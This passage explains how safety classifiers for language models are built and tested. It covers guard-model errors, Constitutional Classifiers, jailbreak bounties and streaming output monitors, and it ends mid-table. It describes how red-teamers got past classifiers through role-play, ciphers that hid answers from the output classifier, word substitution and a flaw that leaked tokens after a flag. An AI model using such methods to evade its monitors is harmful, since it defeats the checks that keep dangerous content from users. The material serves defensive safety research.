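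Young also found that two guards, Granite Guardian 3.2 and an earlier Nemotron model, sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. A language model fine-tuned to write verdicts can still write other text, so a system should treat any guard output other than a valid verdict as a failed check.

Guards also often miss harm that is spread over several steps. *AgentHazard* (2026) divides harmful computer tasks into instructions that each look harmless. No guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone. Even when given all the steps, the best guard, Llama Guard 3 8B, flagged only 27%. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all flagged between 15% and 17%, which suggests that the training data limited performance more than model size did.

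New categories cause similar trouble. When Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on public datasets alone, it caught only 46.0% of violations in unfamiliar categories (recall), although 90.8% of its flags were correct (precision). Adding generated examples of closely related categories raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 75.9%, and F1 rose from 61.1% to 84.4%. Averaging the weights of differently trained versions raised precision to 92.0%, with recall at 85.7%. Developers with an unusual policy should therefore test the guard on examples of that policy, even if the guard accepts any policy as input.

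### When datasets disagree about the same text

Some of a classifier's apparent mistakes come from the labels. Three people labelled each item in WildGuardTest, and they agreed least about whether a response was harmful. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 on that question and 0.72 on whether the response was a refusal. When Oesterling and colleagues had several models label BeaverTails, every pair of models disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the samples.

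Careless labelling explains some of this. *Protect* (2025) relabelled 48,218 texts from public safety datasets with the help of a stronger model, and the new label differed from the original for 20.9% of them. Many of the original labels were based on keywords instead of context.

Other conflicts arise because datasets follow different rules. Llama Guard's policy treats any statement containing a slur about someone's race or religion as unsafe, while HaloGuard 2.0's rules treat a rude response as safe unless it helps someone cause harm. Llama Guard's policy also counts a supportive reply to a suicidal user as unsafe if it does not link to health resources. A guard that applies its own policy correctly can therefore lose points on a benchmark that follows a different one.

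Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of their guard made on the benchmarks. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some errors in both groups. They considered about two-thirds of the errors to be the guard's own mistakes. They judged the errors by their own rules, so another team might divide them differently. Even so, the gaps of one or two points between the best guards are too small to show which is better.

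Calvi and colleagues cleaned up training data by removing examples when a language model's label differed from the existing one. This eliminates many errors but can discard difficult cases that people had labelled correctly. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) keeps more of the difficult cases. It combines nine datasets under 15 harm categories and accepts a label automatically only if three models give the same verdict and categories, leaving people to decide the rest.

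Correcting a test set can introduce bias. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports "de-noised" scores, which count a guard's apparent errors as correct when the benchmark label was wrong. The correction leaves out cases where the guard matched a wrong label, so it can only raise the score. A fairer check would relabel a random sample without showing reviewers the guard's verdicts. Singh and colleagues advise anyone who uses their guard to test it against their own policies and users, since its labels may reflect the annotators' cultural backgrounds and interpretations of the rules.

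## Training a classifier on data generated from written rules

The guard models described so far were trained on texts that people or models labelled after they were written. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic instead had a model generate examples from written rules, so Anthropic knew each example's intended label before the model wrote it. The drawback is that the classifier learns from a model's predictions of what users and attackers will write.

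### From a rule to a training example

Sharma and colleagues call the list of rules a constitution. The one in Constitutional AI describes good answers, whereas this one sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. Their list for chemical weapons restricts conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most dangerous chemicals, and about evading the controls on buying them. Permitted content falls into three groups:

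- harmless chemistry, such as how batteries or fermentation work;
- harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as writing a phishing scam;
- harmless requests on other subjects, such as gardening advice.

Phishing counts as permitted because this classifier only has to catch chemical weapons. The main model's refusal training must handle the phishing request. The permitted list also reuses some wording from the restricted one. "Scaling up production" is on the restricted list for chemicals and the permitted list for agriculture, presumably so that the classifier can't rely on the phrase alone.

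Anthropic built the training data in five steps:

1. A helpful-only model writes queries for the categories on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each query.
3. A language model with written instructions removes accidental refusals.
4. Automated transformations vary the text. They translate or paraphrase it, change the instructions that precede the conversation, or rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination.
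5. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless text from outside contractors. It did not use customers' conversations for this.

Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or drifts off topic. If those outputs stayed in the data labeled "harmful", the classifier would learn to flag refusals, so Sharma and colleagues consider the third step crucial.

Two classifiers were trained on the generated data. An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the response and updates its score at every token. Because the output classifier does not read the prompt, the input classifier is also trained to block attempts to set up a private code, whatever the subject.

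Both worked best when training started from a model that had only been pre-trained. Starting from a chat model with refusal training worked less well, probably because that model had already learned a broader definition of harm. For example, it might treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous when the constitution restricts only chemical weapons.

### Attacks written by a model

The transformations in the fourth step are fairly mechanical. For more elaborate attacks, Sharma and colleagues gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it to invent new ones. The model outlined a conversation in stages, then wrote out each stage, producing long attacks spread over several turns. Successful attacks went into a pool of examples for later attempts.

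Many of these attacks produced harmful answers that didn't address the original question. Training on them made the classifiers worse, so Sharma and colleagues kept an attack only if its answer overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question asked directly. They also added about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons, for the same reason that refusal training includes boundary cases. Together, the attacks and harmless questions made up less than 2% of the training data.

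Sharma and colleagues left even this small share out of a later system because some of the supposedly harmless questions came too close to the restricted categories, which blurred the line between harmless and restricted content.

### Why the rules also list what is permitted

Including permitted categories in the written rules reduces the classifier's false positives. It also helps the classifier catch more attacks, because developers usually set the threshold to keep false positives below some limit, and with fewer false positives they can lower the threshold for flagging content.

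Suppose the classifier may block at most 1% of harmless traffic, and 2% of harmless traffic is chemistry homework that it scores around 0.8. The threshold then has to be above 0.8, so an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on permitted chemistry lowers the homework scores to 0.2, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch the attack.

Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without the data generated from the permitted list. Both were also trained on the same fixed pool of harmless text. At the same limits on false positives, the permitted categories improved robustness by over 40%, so general harmless text is a poor substitute for examples near the boundary. Removing any one of the three permitted groups also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. In early experiments, the team reduced false positives further by adding wrongly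 blocked subjects to the permitted list and retraining.

### The first trial: ten questions and a strict prototype

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems in different ways, and their results are easy to mix up.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted content | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons only |
| Classifiers trained from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
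| Attacks written by a model in the training data | Yes | No |
| Main test | People trying to jailbreak it | About 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | Refused about 44% | Refused 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

For the first system, Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus grade about 800 applications for skill, effort and ethics, then invited 405 of the applicants. About 183 became active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. Participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a single strategy that obtained answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports of their time, which may be too high.

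The team graded the answers with rubrics. For each question, a helpful-only model wrote several answers, and a language model listed the specific details in each, such as a temperature or a piece of equipment. It then merged the lists into one rubric, usually with 8 to 18 topics, and a grader model gave an answer one point for each topic it covered. The pass mark was again half the average helpful-only score. One rubric had 12 topics, and helpful-only answers covered 9.2 of them on average, so an answer needed five points to pass.

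Participants submitted 113 reports. The team excluded 28, mostly because they did not apply or attacked the wrong subject. None of the remaining reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to match the full detail of a helpful-only answer, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result.

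One report seemed to succeed on all ten. The team traced it to an error in the software around the classifier, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the response. An attacker can exploit that kind of error no matter how good the classifier is.

The rubrics probably overstated how much harmful information people got. In the best reports, participants often reworded a dangerous question as a general scientific one, or asked for very long answers that happened to cover many topics. Sharma and colleagues read some of these answers and found them much less useful than the helpful-only model's answers. But participants had little reason to improve an answer once it reached half detail, so the trial does not show how much harmful information a determined attacker could have got.

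The biggest limitation is that the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Refusing that much gives attackers few chances to succeed, but no company could sell such a system. The trial shows that universal jailbreaks are hard to find when a developer tolerates that many wrongful refusals.

### Whether partial jailbreaks matter

The software developer Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues justify the focus on universal jailbreaks by arguing that a non-expert would need help at many separate steps.

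They illustrate this with a simple model in which every step must succeed. A person has a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half detail the other 40%. The chance of completing one step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

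compared with 0.95 for someone with a helpful-only model. Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from 0.95^50, or about 8%, to 0.77^50, or about 0.0002%. Over five steps, it falls only from 77% to 27%.

So Willison's objection has force for short tasks, where the safeguard in this model reduces the chance of success by a factor of about three rather than tens of thousands. The model also treats the steps as independent, but a real attacker could notice a failed step and ask again. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not an estimate of risk.

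### How much each layer contributed

The team then tested different combinations of safeguards on a random 10% of the trial's prompts, again counting an answer as harmful if it reached the half-detail threshold.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

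Only 16% of attacks worked on a helpful-only model, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. The model answered the altered questions, and its answers earned few points on the rubrics for the original ones. The other 84% of attacks would have failed without any safeguard, so they should not count as evidence that a safeguard works.

Compared with the 16%, refusal training reduced successful attacks by about an eighth, and adding both classifiers brought the reduction to about 97%. Most of the gain came from the input classifier. But people had written all of these prompts to get past a system with classifiers. Someone facing refusal training alone would not need to disguise a question so heavily, and would probably get a more useful answer.

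The team also retrained the first system's classifiers with the improved methods it had developed for the second system. The new version stopped more of the same attacks and refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, down from 44%. However, nobody had designed these attacks to beat the new version.

### The second system: a practical refusal rate

For the second system, the team expanded the permitted list, generated more data and used more kinds of transformation. The classifiers guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test prompts targeted ten questions about chemical weapons and combined known jailbreak techniques with ciphers, translations and rewording. The team dropped any prompt that did not get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

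Because of this filter, the attack success rate without classifiers was much higher than in the component test. Refusal training alone let 86% of the attacks succeed, and adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. No single technique worked on all ten questions. The test included 5,681 prompts built from techniques the team had kept out of the training data, so the classifiers were not simply recognising attacks they had already seen. However, a program had assembled these attacks in advance, and unlike a person, it could not study a blocked prompt and try something else.

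The rubric was also less demanding here. An answer had to cover at least two topics and at least a quarter as many as the average helpful-only answer, and another model had to agree that it addressed the original question. On the 12-topic rubric described above, three topics would have been enough. This makes it easier for an attack to count as a success, so 4.4% is a fairly conservative figure for this set of prompts.

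On 5,000 conversations from ordinary traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic, the increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%.

Chemists, especially those doing advanced work, would notice the classifiers more than these averages suggest. In 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the total. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science test, but only 1.50% of those in MMLU, an easier one.

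The team also compared its classifiers with a simpler way to apply written rules, which is to prompt an existing model to judge each text. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. The classifiers, which were smaller, less capable models trained on thousands of examples generated from the rules, stopped more attacks than any of these setups, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less to run.

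### Larger classifiers and more data

The larger open guard models compared earlier were not consistently better than the smaller ones, but they had different training data, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of size. Sharma and colleagues used the same data to train classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series. At a fixed false positive rate, the larger classifiers caught more attacks. Larger input classifiers also had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar attack techniques.

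Claude 3.5 Haiku classifiers also caught substantially more attacks when the team trained them on larger fractions of the full dataset. Adding more kinds of transformation generally helped as well.

Unexpectedly, the output classifiers did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar techniques disrupted the main model more, so its answers looked odd and were easier to spot. Also, only the prompts were new, and the output classifier doesn't take prompts as input.

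When the team compared classifiers that caught the same share of attacks, the larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions. This suggests that many of the wrongful flags come from small models' limited capability in chemistry. A developer can reduce them by using a larger classifier, but has to pay to run it on every conversation.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic's public contest ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons, and participants had to get it to answer eight questions in order. Nearly 14,000 people tried, and 339 got past at least the first question. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

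No participant got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two days. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported the first success before anyone had confirmed a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. Another was a borderline case, because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question. The other two used methods that did not carry over well enough from question to question. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

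The successful methods included role-play, ciphers that hid the answer from the output classifier, and harmless words in place of dangerous ones. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The last question took at least three more hours even after the first seven, so a jailbreak that worked on most questions still needed adjusting for the next.

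The jailbroken answers that passed were less complete than those of an unguarded, helpful-only model, averaging 4.8 rubric points across the eight questions compared with 7.0. On one question, though, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher (4.8 against 4.4). Participants also moved on as soon as they passed, so the jailbreaks might have produced more complete answers if they had continued.

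In some ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback on the sixth question. A real attacker could learn whether an answer was good enough only by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could otherwise have looked for accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. The grader made some mistakes, such as refusing to grade about 10% of the answers to the fourth question, but Anthropic calculates that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions.

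The result nevertheless weakens the conclusion of the first trial, in which a similar amount of effort produced no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues later found 13 serious weaknesses in another system trained the same way, including four jailbreaks that got it to answer all eight of their questions at half detail. Those four took an average of 27 hours to find. These classifiers make universal jailbreaks hard to find, but a skilled person can still find one in a week.

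### From the laboratory to real traffic

Anthropic began using the method in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, at first covering only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a constitution with a middle category for uses that may be legitimate but could also help an attacker. Shortly before the release, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system. The classifiers meant for release blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the system in the first trial. However, these classifiers were smaller than those in the public demonstration and had a lower target for false positives, so Anthropic cautions that they could be less robust to new attacks.

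Generated data also let developers respond quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak. A model writes many variations on it, and the developer retrains the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this by splitting about 16,000 prompts from the first trial by date. Training on variations of the earlier prompts cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, although releasing it could take days. The same people had written the earlier and later prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that the method helps less against attacks of a different kind.

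The retraining also raised false positives on difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects that more generated examples of harmless advanced biology would correct this, as expanding the permitted list did for chemistry.

Such corrections work only for harmless uses that someone has thought of. Anthropic saw this in a classifier it built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic tested the classifier on several hundred generated prompts. It caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. On real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A separate tool that summarised several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as discussions of the news. The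 generated prompts had been clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while many real conversations fell in between.

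## Judging a response while it is being written

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. If a safety classifier can judge only finished answers, the system must either hold back the whole answer until it has been checked, or show the text at once and remove it if the classifier flags it. At 40 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 12.5 seconds to write. The first option makes the user wait that long, and the second gives them that long to read or copy the text before it is removed. A streaming classifier, such as the output classifier in Constitutional Classifiers, scores the answer token by token and can stop it midway.

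A streaming classifier has a harder task because it must judge a prefix, the part of the answer written so far, without the tokens that the model has yet to write (*FreoStream*, 2026). Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that starts to describe what someone would need to make a compound. It could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. If the classifier stops the answer here, it may cut off a legitimate explanation. If it waits until the answer is clearly harmful, the user has already seen some of the harmful text.

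### Why ordinary guards struggle with partial answers

Running an ordinary guard repeatedly as the answer grows wastes computation. Checking a 512-token answer every 32 tokens takes 16 checks, and because each check starts from the beginning, the guard reads 4,352 tokens in total. A streaming classifier keeps its earlier computations and reads each token once. In tests by Alibaba's Qwen team (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025), the streaming guard's processing time grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length, while the ordinary guard's grew much faster.

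Ordinary guards also make more mistakes on partial text. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on complete answers. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it judged them complete, but 36.8% when it judged them as they were being written. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, saw the same problem on a test set that includes models' reasoning. Llama Guard 3 flagged 59.4% of the safe responses at some point, and the ordinary version of Qwen3Guard flagged 45.4%, compared with 12.6% for its streaming version.

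A guard that checks a response after every token has many chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. If each token of a harmless response had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the guard, it would stop 39% of 500-token responses. Neighbouring tokens usually get similar scores, so the real effect is smaller, but a streaming guard still needs training on partial responses and a careful rule for when to stop a response.

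### Predicting the final label from every prefix

Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict, from each prefix, whether the whole answer would turn out to be harmful. Each training answer has a single label, y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. After token t, the classifier gives a probability p_t. Training minimises

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ over t of [ −y × log p_t − (1 − y) × log(1 − p_t) ]

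The sum pushes the score at every position towards the final label. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier predicting text like an ordinary language model, which helps prevent overfitting.

An innocent opening is labeled "harmful" in training if the answer later becomes harmful, but the same opening also appears in harmless answers, where it is labeled "harmless". If 30% of the training answers with a certain opening turn out to be harmful, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives that opening a score of 0.30. The score can then rise or fall as the answer becomes clearer. One drawback is that the 30% comes from the training data, where harmful answers are far more common than in ordinary traffic.

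In use, the system stops the answer as soon as one score passes the threshold, even if later scores would have been low. Sharma and colleagues prepared the classifier for this by gradually replacing each raw score in the loss with the highest score so far:

score_t = (1 − ω) × p_t + ω × max(p_1, …, p_t)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. For example, if the first three tokens of a harmless answer get raw scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the third token adds −log(1 − 0.3), or 0.36, to the loss at the start of training. Once ω is 1, the third token is counted at the second token's score of 0.7 and adds 1.20. The second token's high score now increases the loss at every later position, so training pushes that score down more strongly.

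Sharma and colleagues found that this improved performance. They avoided using the highest score from the beginning because only the highest-scoring token would then receive a correction, which can make training unstable. With raw scores, every token receives its own correction.

### Marking where harm begins

Another approach is to label the text before the harm begins as safe and everything after as unsafe. This requires people to find the token where the label changes, and they often disagree about which one it is. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) explains that harm often depends on how words combine and on their context, so a single token has no stable label. Its test set, SingStreamBench, instead labels prefixes that grow one sentence at a time.

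For Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen team used models to estimate the point in each harmful answer:

1. Several language models continue the answer from each token. Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version for finished text, judges the completed answers. The token passes this check if at least 85% of them are unsafe or "controversial", a label for content that some policies would allow.
2. A larger model reads only the text up to that token and decides whether it is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
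3. The first token that meets both conditions becomes the boundary. It and all later tokens get the answer's label, and earlier tokens count as safe.

When a prompt is harmful, a model may continue the reply in a harmful way whatever the reply contains so far. Without the second check, the boundary could therefore fall on an innocent opening word.

The streaming guard scored about two F1 points lower on average than Qwen3Guard-Gen because it judges partial text. The Qwen team asked people to mark the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence in 86.0% of them. Reasoning traces were harder because they are informal and loosely structured. On 569 responses that included them, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens only 66.8% of the time.

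### A guard that judged the prompt

For HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues labelled the point where harm begins, which they call the onset. In their first training set, a judge model quoted the earliest harmful passage in each unsafe answer, and software located that quotation in the answer. They weighted tokens within 16 positions of a change from safe to harmful text five times as heavily in the loss, so that the guard would learn when to stop an answer.

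Of 144,721 unsafe answers, 97.8% were harmful from the first token, so few changed from safe to harmful partway through. The guard could therefore do well in training by judging from the prompt alone whether an answer was likely to be harmful.

To test for this, Lenin and colleagues built 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. A guard handles a pair correctly if it stops only the harmful answer.

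| What the first guard stopped | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful answer | 13.9% |
| Both answers | 45.8% |
| Neither answer | 40.4% |
| Only the safe answer | 0% |

The guard treated the safe and harmful answers to the same prompt alike in 86% of pairs, which suggests that it was mostly responding to the prompt. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. Without the safe answers for comparison, these early flags could have been mistaken for an ability to predict harm.

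Lenin and colleagues then generated 106,043 corrective answers, based partly on the guard's benchmark mistakes. Each safe answer had a harmful counterpart with the same prompt and a similar length and vocabulary. About half of the harmful answers began with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. A model wrote the safe and harmful parts separately, so the researchers knew exactly where the harmful text began.

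Two earlier attempts show why the pairing matters. In one, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts. This halved the false positive rate but reduced recall by 17 percentage points, because the guard began to treat whole subjects as safe. In the other, different models wrote the safe and harmful answers. The guard then handled 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the guard partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

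For the final version, they fine-tuned a copy of the first guard on the corrective data and averaged its weights with the original's. The average F1 score over the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. Across all 12,347 benchmark answers, the false positive rate fell from 23.0% to 14.3%, and the share of harmful answers missed fell from 30.2% to 19.5%.

Averaging also reduced the guard's ability to catch harm midway through an answer. In an earlier round, the averaged guard had a macro F1 of 81.0 and an onset recall of 47.6%, compared with 76.3 and 72.6% for the corrected guard alone. The averaged guard scored higher on the benchmarks because they measure whether a guard ever stops an answer, regardless of when. A developer who mainly wants to stop harm early might reasonably choose a version closer to the corrected guard.

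### Turning scores into a decision to stop

The simplest rule is to stop at the first score above a threshold, but one stray score can then end a harmless answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two unsafe tokens in a row. HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer if either condition holds:

- one token scores at least 0.975;
- two tokens in a row score at least 0.70.

The table applies this rule to an invented series of scores.

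| Token | Score | Single threshold of 0.70 | HaloGuard 2.0's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Continue | Continue |
| 2 | 0.72 | Stop | Continue: the previous score was too low |
| 3 | 0.40 | – | Continue |
| 4 | 0.75 | – | Continue: the previous score was too low |
| 5 | 0.81 | – | Stop: second score in a row of at least 0.70 |

The single threshold stops the response at the second token, and HaloGuard's rule stops it at the fifth. Waiting was right if the drop to 0.40 means the second token was a false alarm, but if the answer was already harmful, the user has seen three more tokens of it.

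The 0.975 condition is meant to catch very short harmful answers. A rule that needs a long run of high scores can't catch a one-word answer, though it can still do well on benchmarks, where most harmful answers are long. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 has this weakness because it needs three high scores in a row. Probes also produce stray scores, so Cunningham and colleagues smooth theirs over 16 tokens.

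Li and colleagues use a different rule for their guard, the streaming content monitor. It stops an answer after k harmful tokens, consecutive or not. With a threshold of 0.70, the scores in the table would trigger a stop at the fourth token if k is 2 and at the fifth if k is 3. Raising k increased precision from about 84% to 98% but reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where wrongful stops would annoy users.

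Whatever rule is used to stop a response, the user may already have seen the tokens between where the harmful content begins and where the response stops. For the most dangerous subjects, Lenin and colleagues advise developers to hold back a short stretch of text before showing it.

### Forecasting harm

A guard trained to find the onset is supposed to wait until the text is harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained StreamGuard to estimate how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. For a given prefix, four language models each write four continuations. A safety judge scores each completed answer from 0 to 1, and the average becomes the training target:

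target = (score 1 + score 2 + … + score 16) / 16

If the judge scores 12 of the 16 completed answers 1 and the other four 0, the target is 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target if its continuations are usually harmless, even when the original answer turned harmful. Sharma and colleagues' method also learns from what follows each prefix, but it has only one outcome per answer and must average over many similar answers. StreamGuard gets a steadier target for each prefix but has to generate all the continuations.

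Kavumba and colleagues tested the guards on the Qwen team's 813 harmful answers. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence. They measured false positives separately, on safe answers from XSTest.

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

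StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers without stopping more safe ones. But the timing test is a weak test of forecasting because the first sentence is already harmful in 91% of its answers, which leaves little earlier text to forecast from. A guard that judged only the prompt could also do well, although the false positive test offers some protection against that shortcut.

The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. When only Llama 3 8B wrote them, StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful answers on time, compared with 85.9% when only Qwen2.5 7B wrote them. A developer whose model behaves differently from the models used in training may get a less accurate forecast.

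Judging a response by its most harmful continuation, instead of the average, raised on-time stops to 95.1% and false positives to 6.8%. Using the least harmful continuation lowered on-time stops to 82.5% and false positives to 4.1%. The average is a sensible compromise for general use.

### Checking one sentence at a time

SentGuard judges a response after each complete sentence, which usually carries more meaning than its latest token. The system hides each new sentence while SentGuard checks the response so far and the main model writes the next sentence. If the check finds no harm, the system shows the user the hidden sentence.

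Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on StreamSafe, a dataset of 62,000 full and partial conversations with more examples around the first harmful sentence. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard caught 88.7% of harmful answers within two sentences, compared with 61.3% for a version trained only on full answers.

The table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on four public test sets. A safe answer counts as flagged if the guard marks it as unsafe at any point.

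| Test set | Harmful answers caught within two sentences: SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Safe answers flagged: SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| SafeRLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Across test sets that include StreamSafe, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe ones. Its false positive rate on SafeRLHF was twice that average. The two-sentence limit runs from the start of the answer, so a guard that stops an answer in the second sentence counts as successful even if the harm doesn't start until the fifth. The test therefore partly rewards the shortcut that Lenin and colleagues found. StreamSafe makes the shortcut less useful in training because it includes safe and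 unsafe answers to similar requests.

Checking sentences need not slow the chatbot much if the model keeps writing during each check. Yu and colleagues simulated 160-token answers divided into 16 pieces of about 10 tokens, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. At 160 tokens a second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write the next piece, so each check finishes before the next piece is written. Only the last check adds a delay, of 36 milliseconds, whereas pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the model sometimes has to wait for a check, and the total delay is about 103 milliseconds. The user also waits slightly longer for the first words, since the system must finish and check a whole piece before showing it.

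Guards that check every token can run alongside the model in the same way, but have much less time for each check. StreamGuard takes 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, depending on the version. HaloGuard 2.0 takes about 24 milliseconds to process one new token from each of 64 conversations at once, or 0.37 milliseconds per token.

### How much of the answer gets through

Li and colleagues trained the streaming content monitor on FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers with a label for every word. They first used a language model to identify the harmful sentences, then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful and words such as "of" as harmless. The rule is crude because it labels ordinary nouns as harmful when they appear in a harmful sentence, but it worked better than using a language model to pick out the harmful words.

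During training, the monitor also judges the answer as a whole. A further loss penalises it for calling an answer harmful when none of the tokens has a high score:

loss = −log(1 − a + a × m)

Here, a is the probability that the whole answer is harmful, and m is the highest token score. If a is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If m rises to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. This trains the monitor to link individual tokens to the harmfulness of the full answer, which it has to judge before the answer is complete.

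The monitor's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers, was between 95.6% and 97.9% depending on its size. The test answers came from the same dataset as the training answers, which makes high scores easier to reach. On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. It stopped about half within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. In a 1,000-token answer, 18% is 180 tokens, enough for several steps of a procedure.

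The methods measure timing in different ways.

| Guard | What it learns to predict | When it stops harmful answers | Safe answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | Whether harm has begun | 89.9% by the end of the first harmful sentence | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard 8B | How harmful the continuation will be | 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence | 4.5% |
| SentGuard | Whether the text so far is unsafe | 90.5% within the first two sentences | 7.4% |
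| Streaming content monitor | Which words are harmful, and whether the whole answer is | After 18% of tokens on average | 2.1% to 3.9% |

Only the first two rows come from the same tests, so the table cannot show which of the four guards is best. A fairer comparison would set every guard to the same false positive rate. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) does this for Qwen3Guard-Stream, SingProbe and its own detector, ToRA, using the 813 harmful answers from the Qwen team.

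| Detector | Harmful answers caught at 5% false positives | Median delay at 5% | Median delay at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
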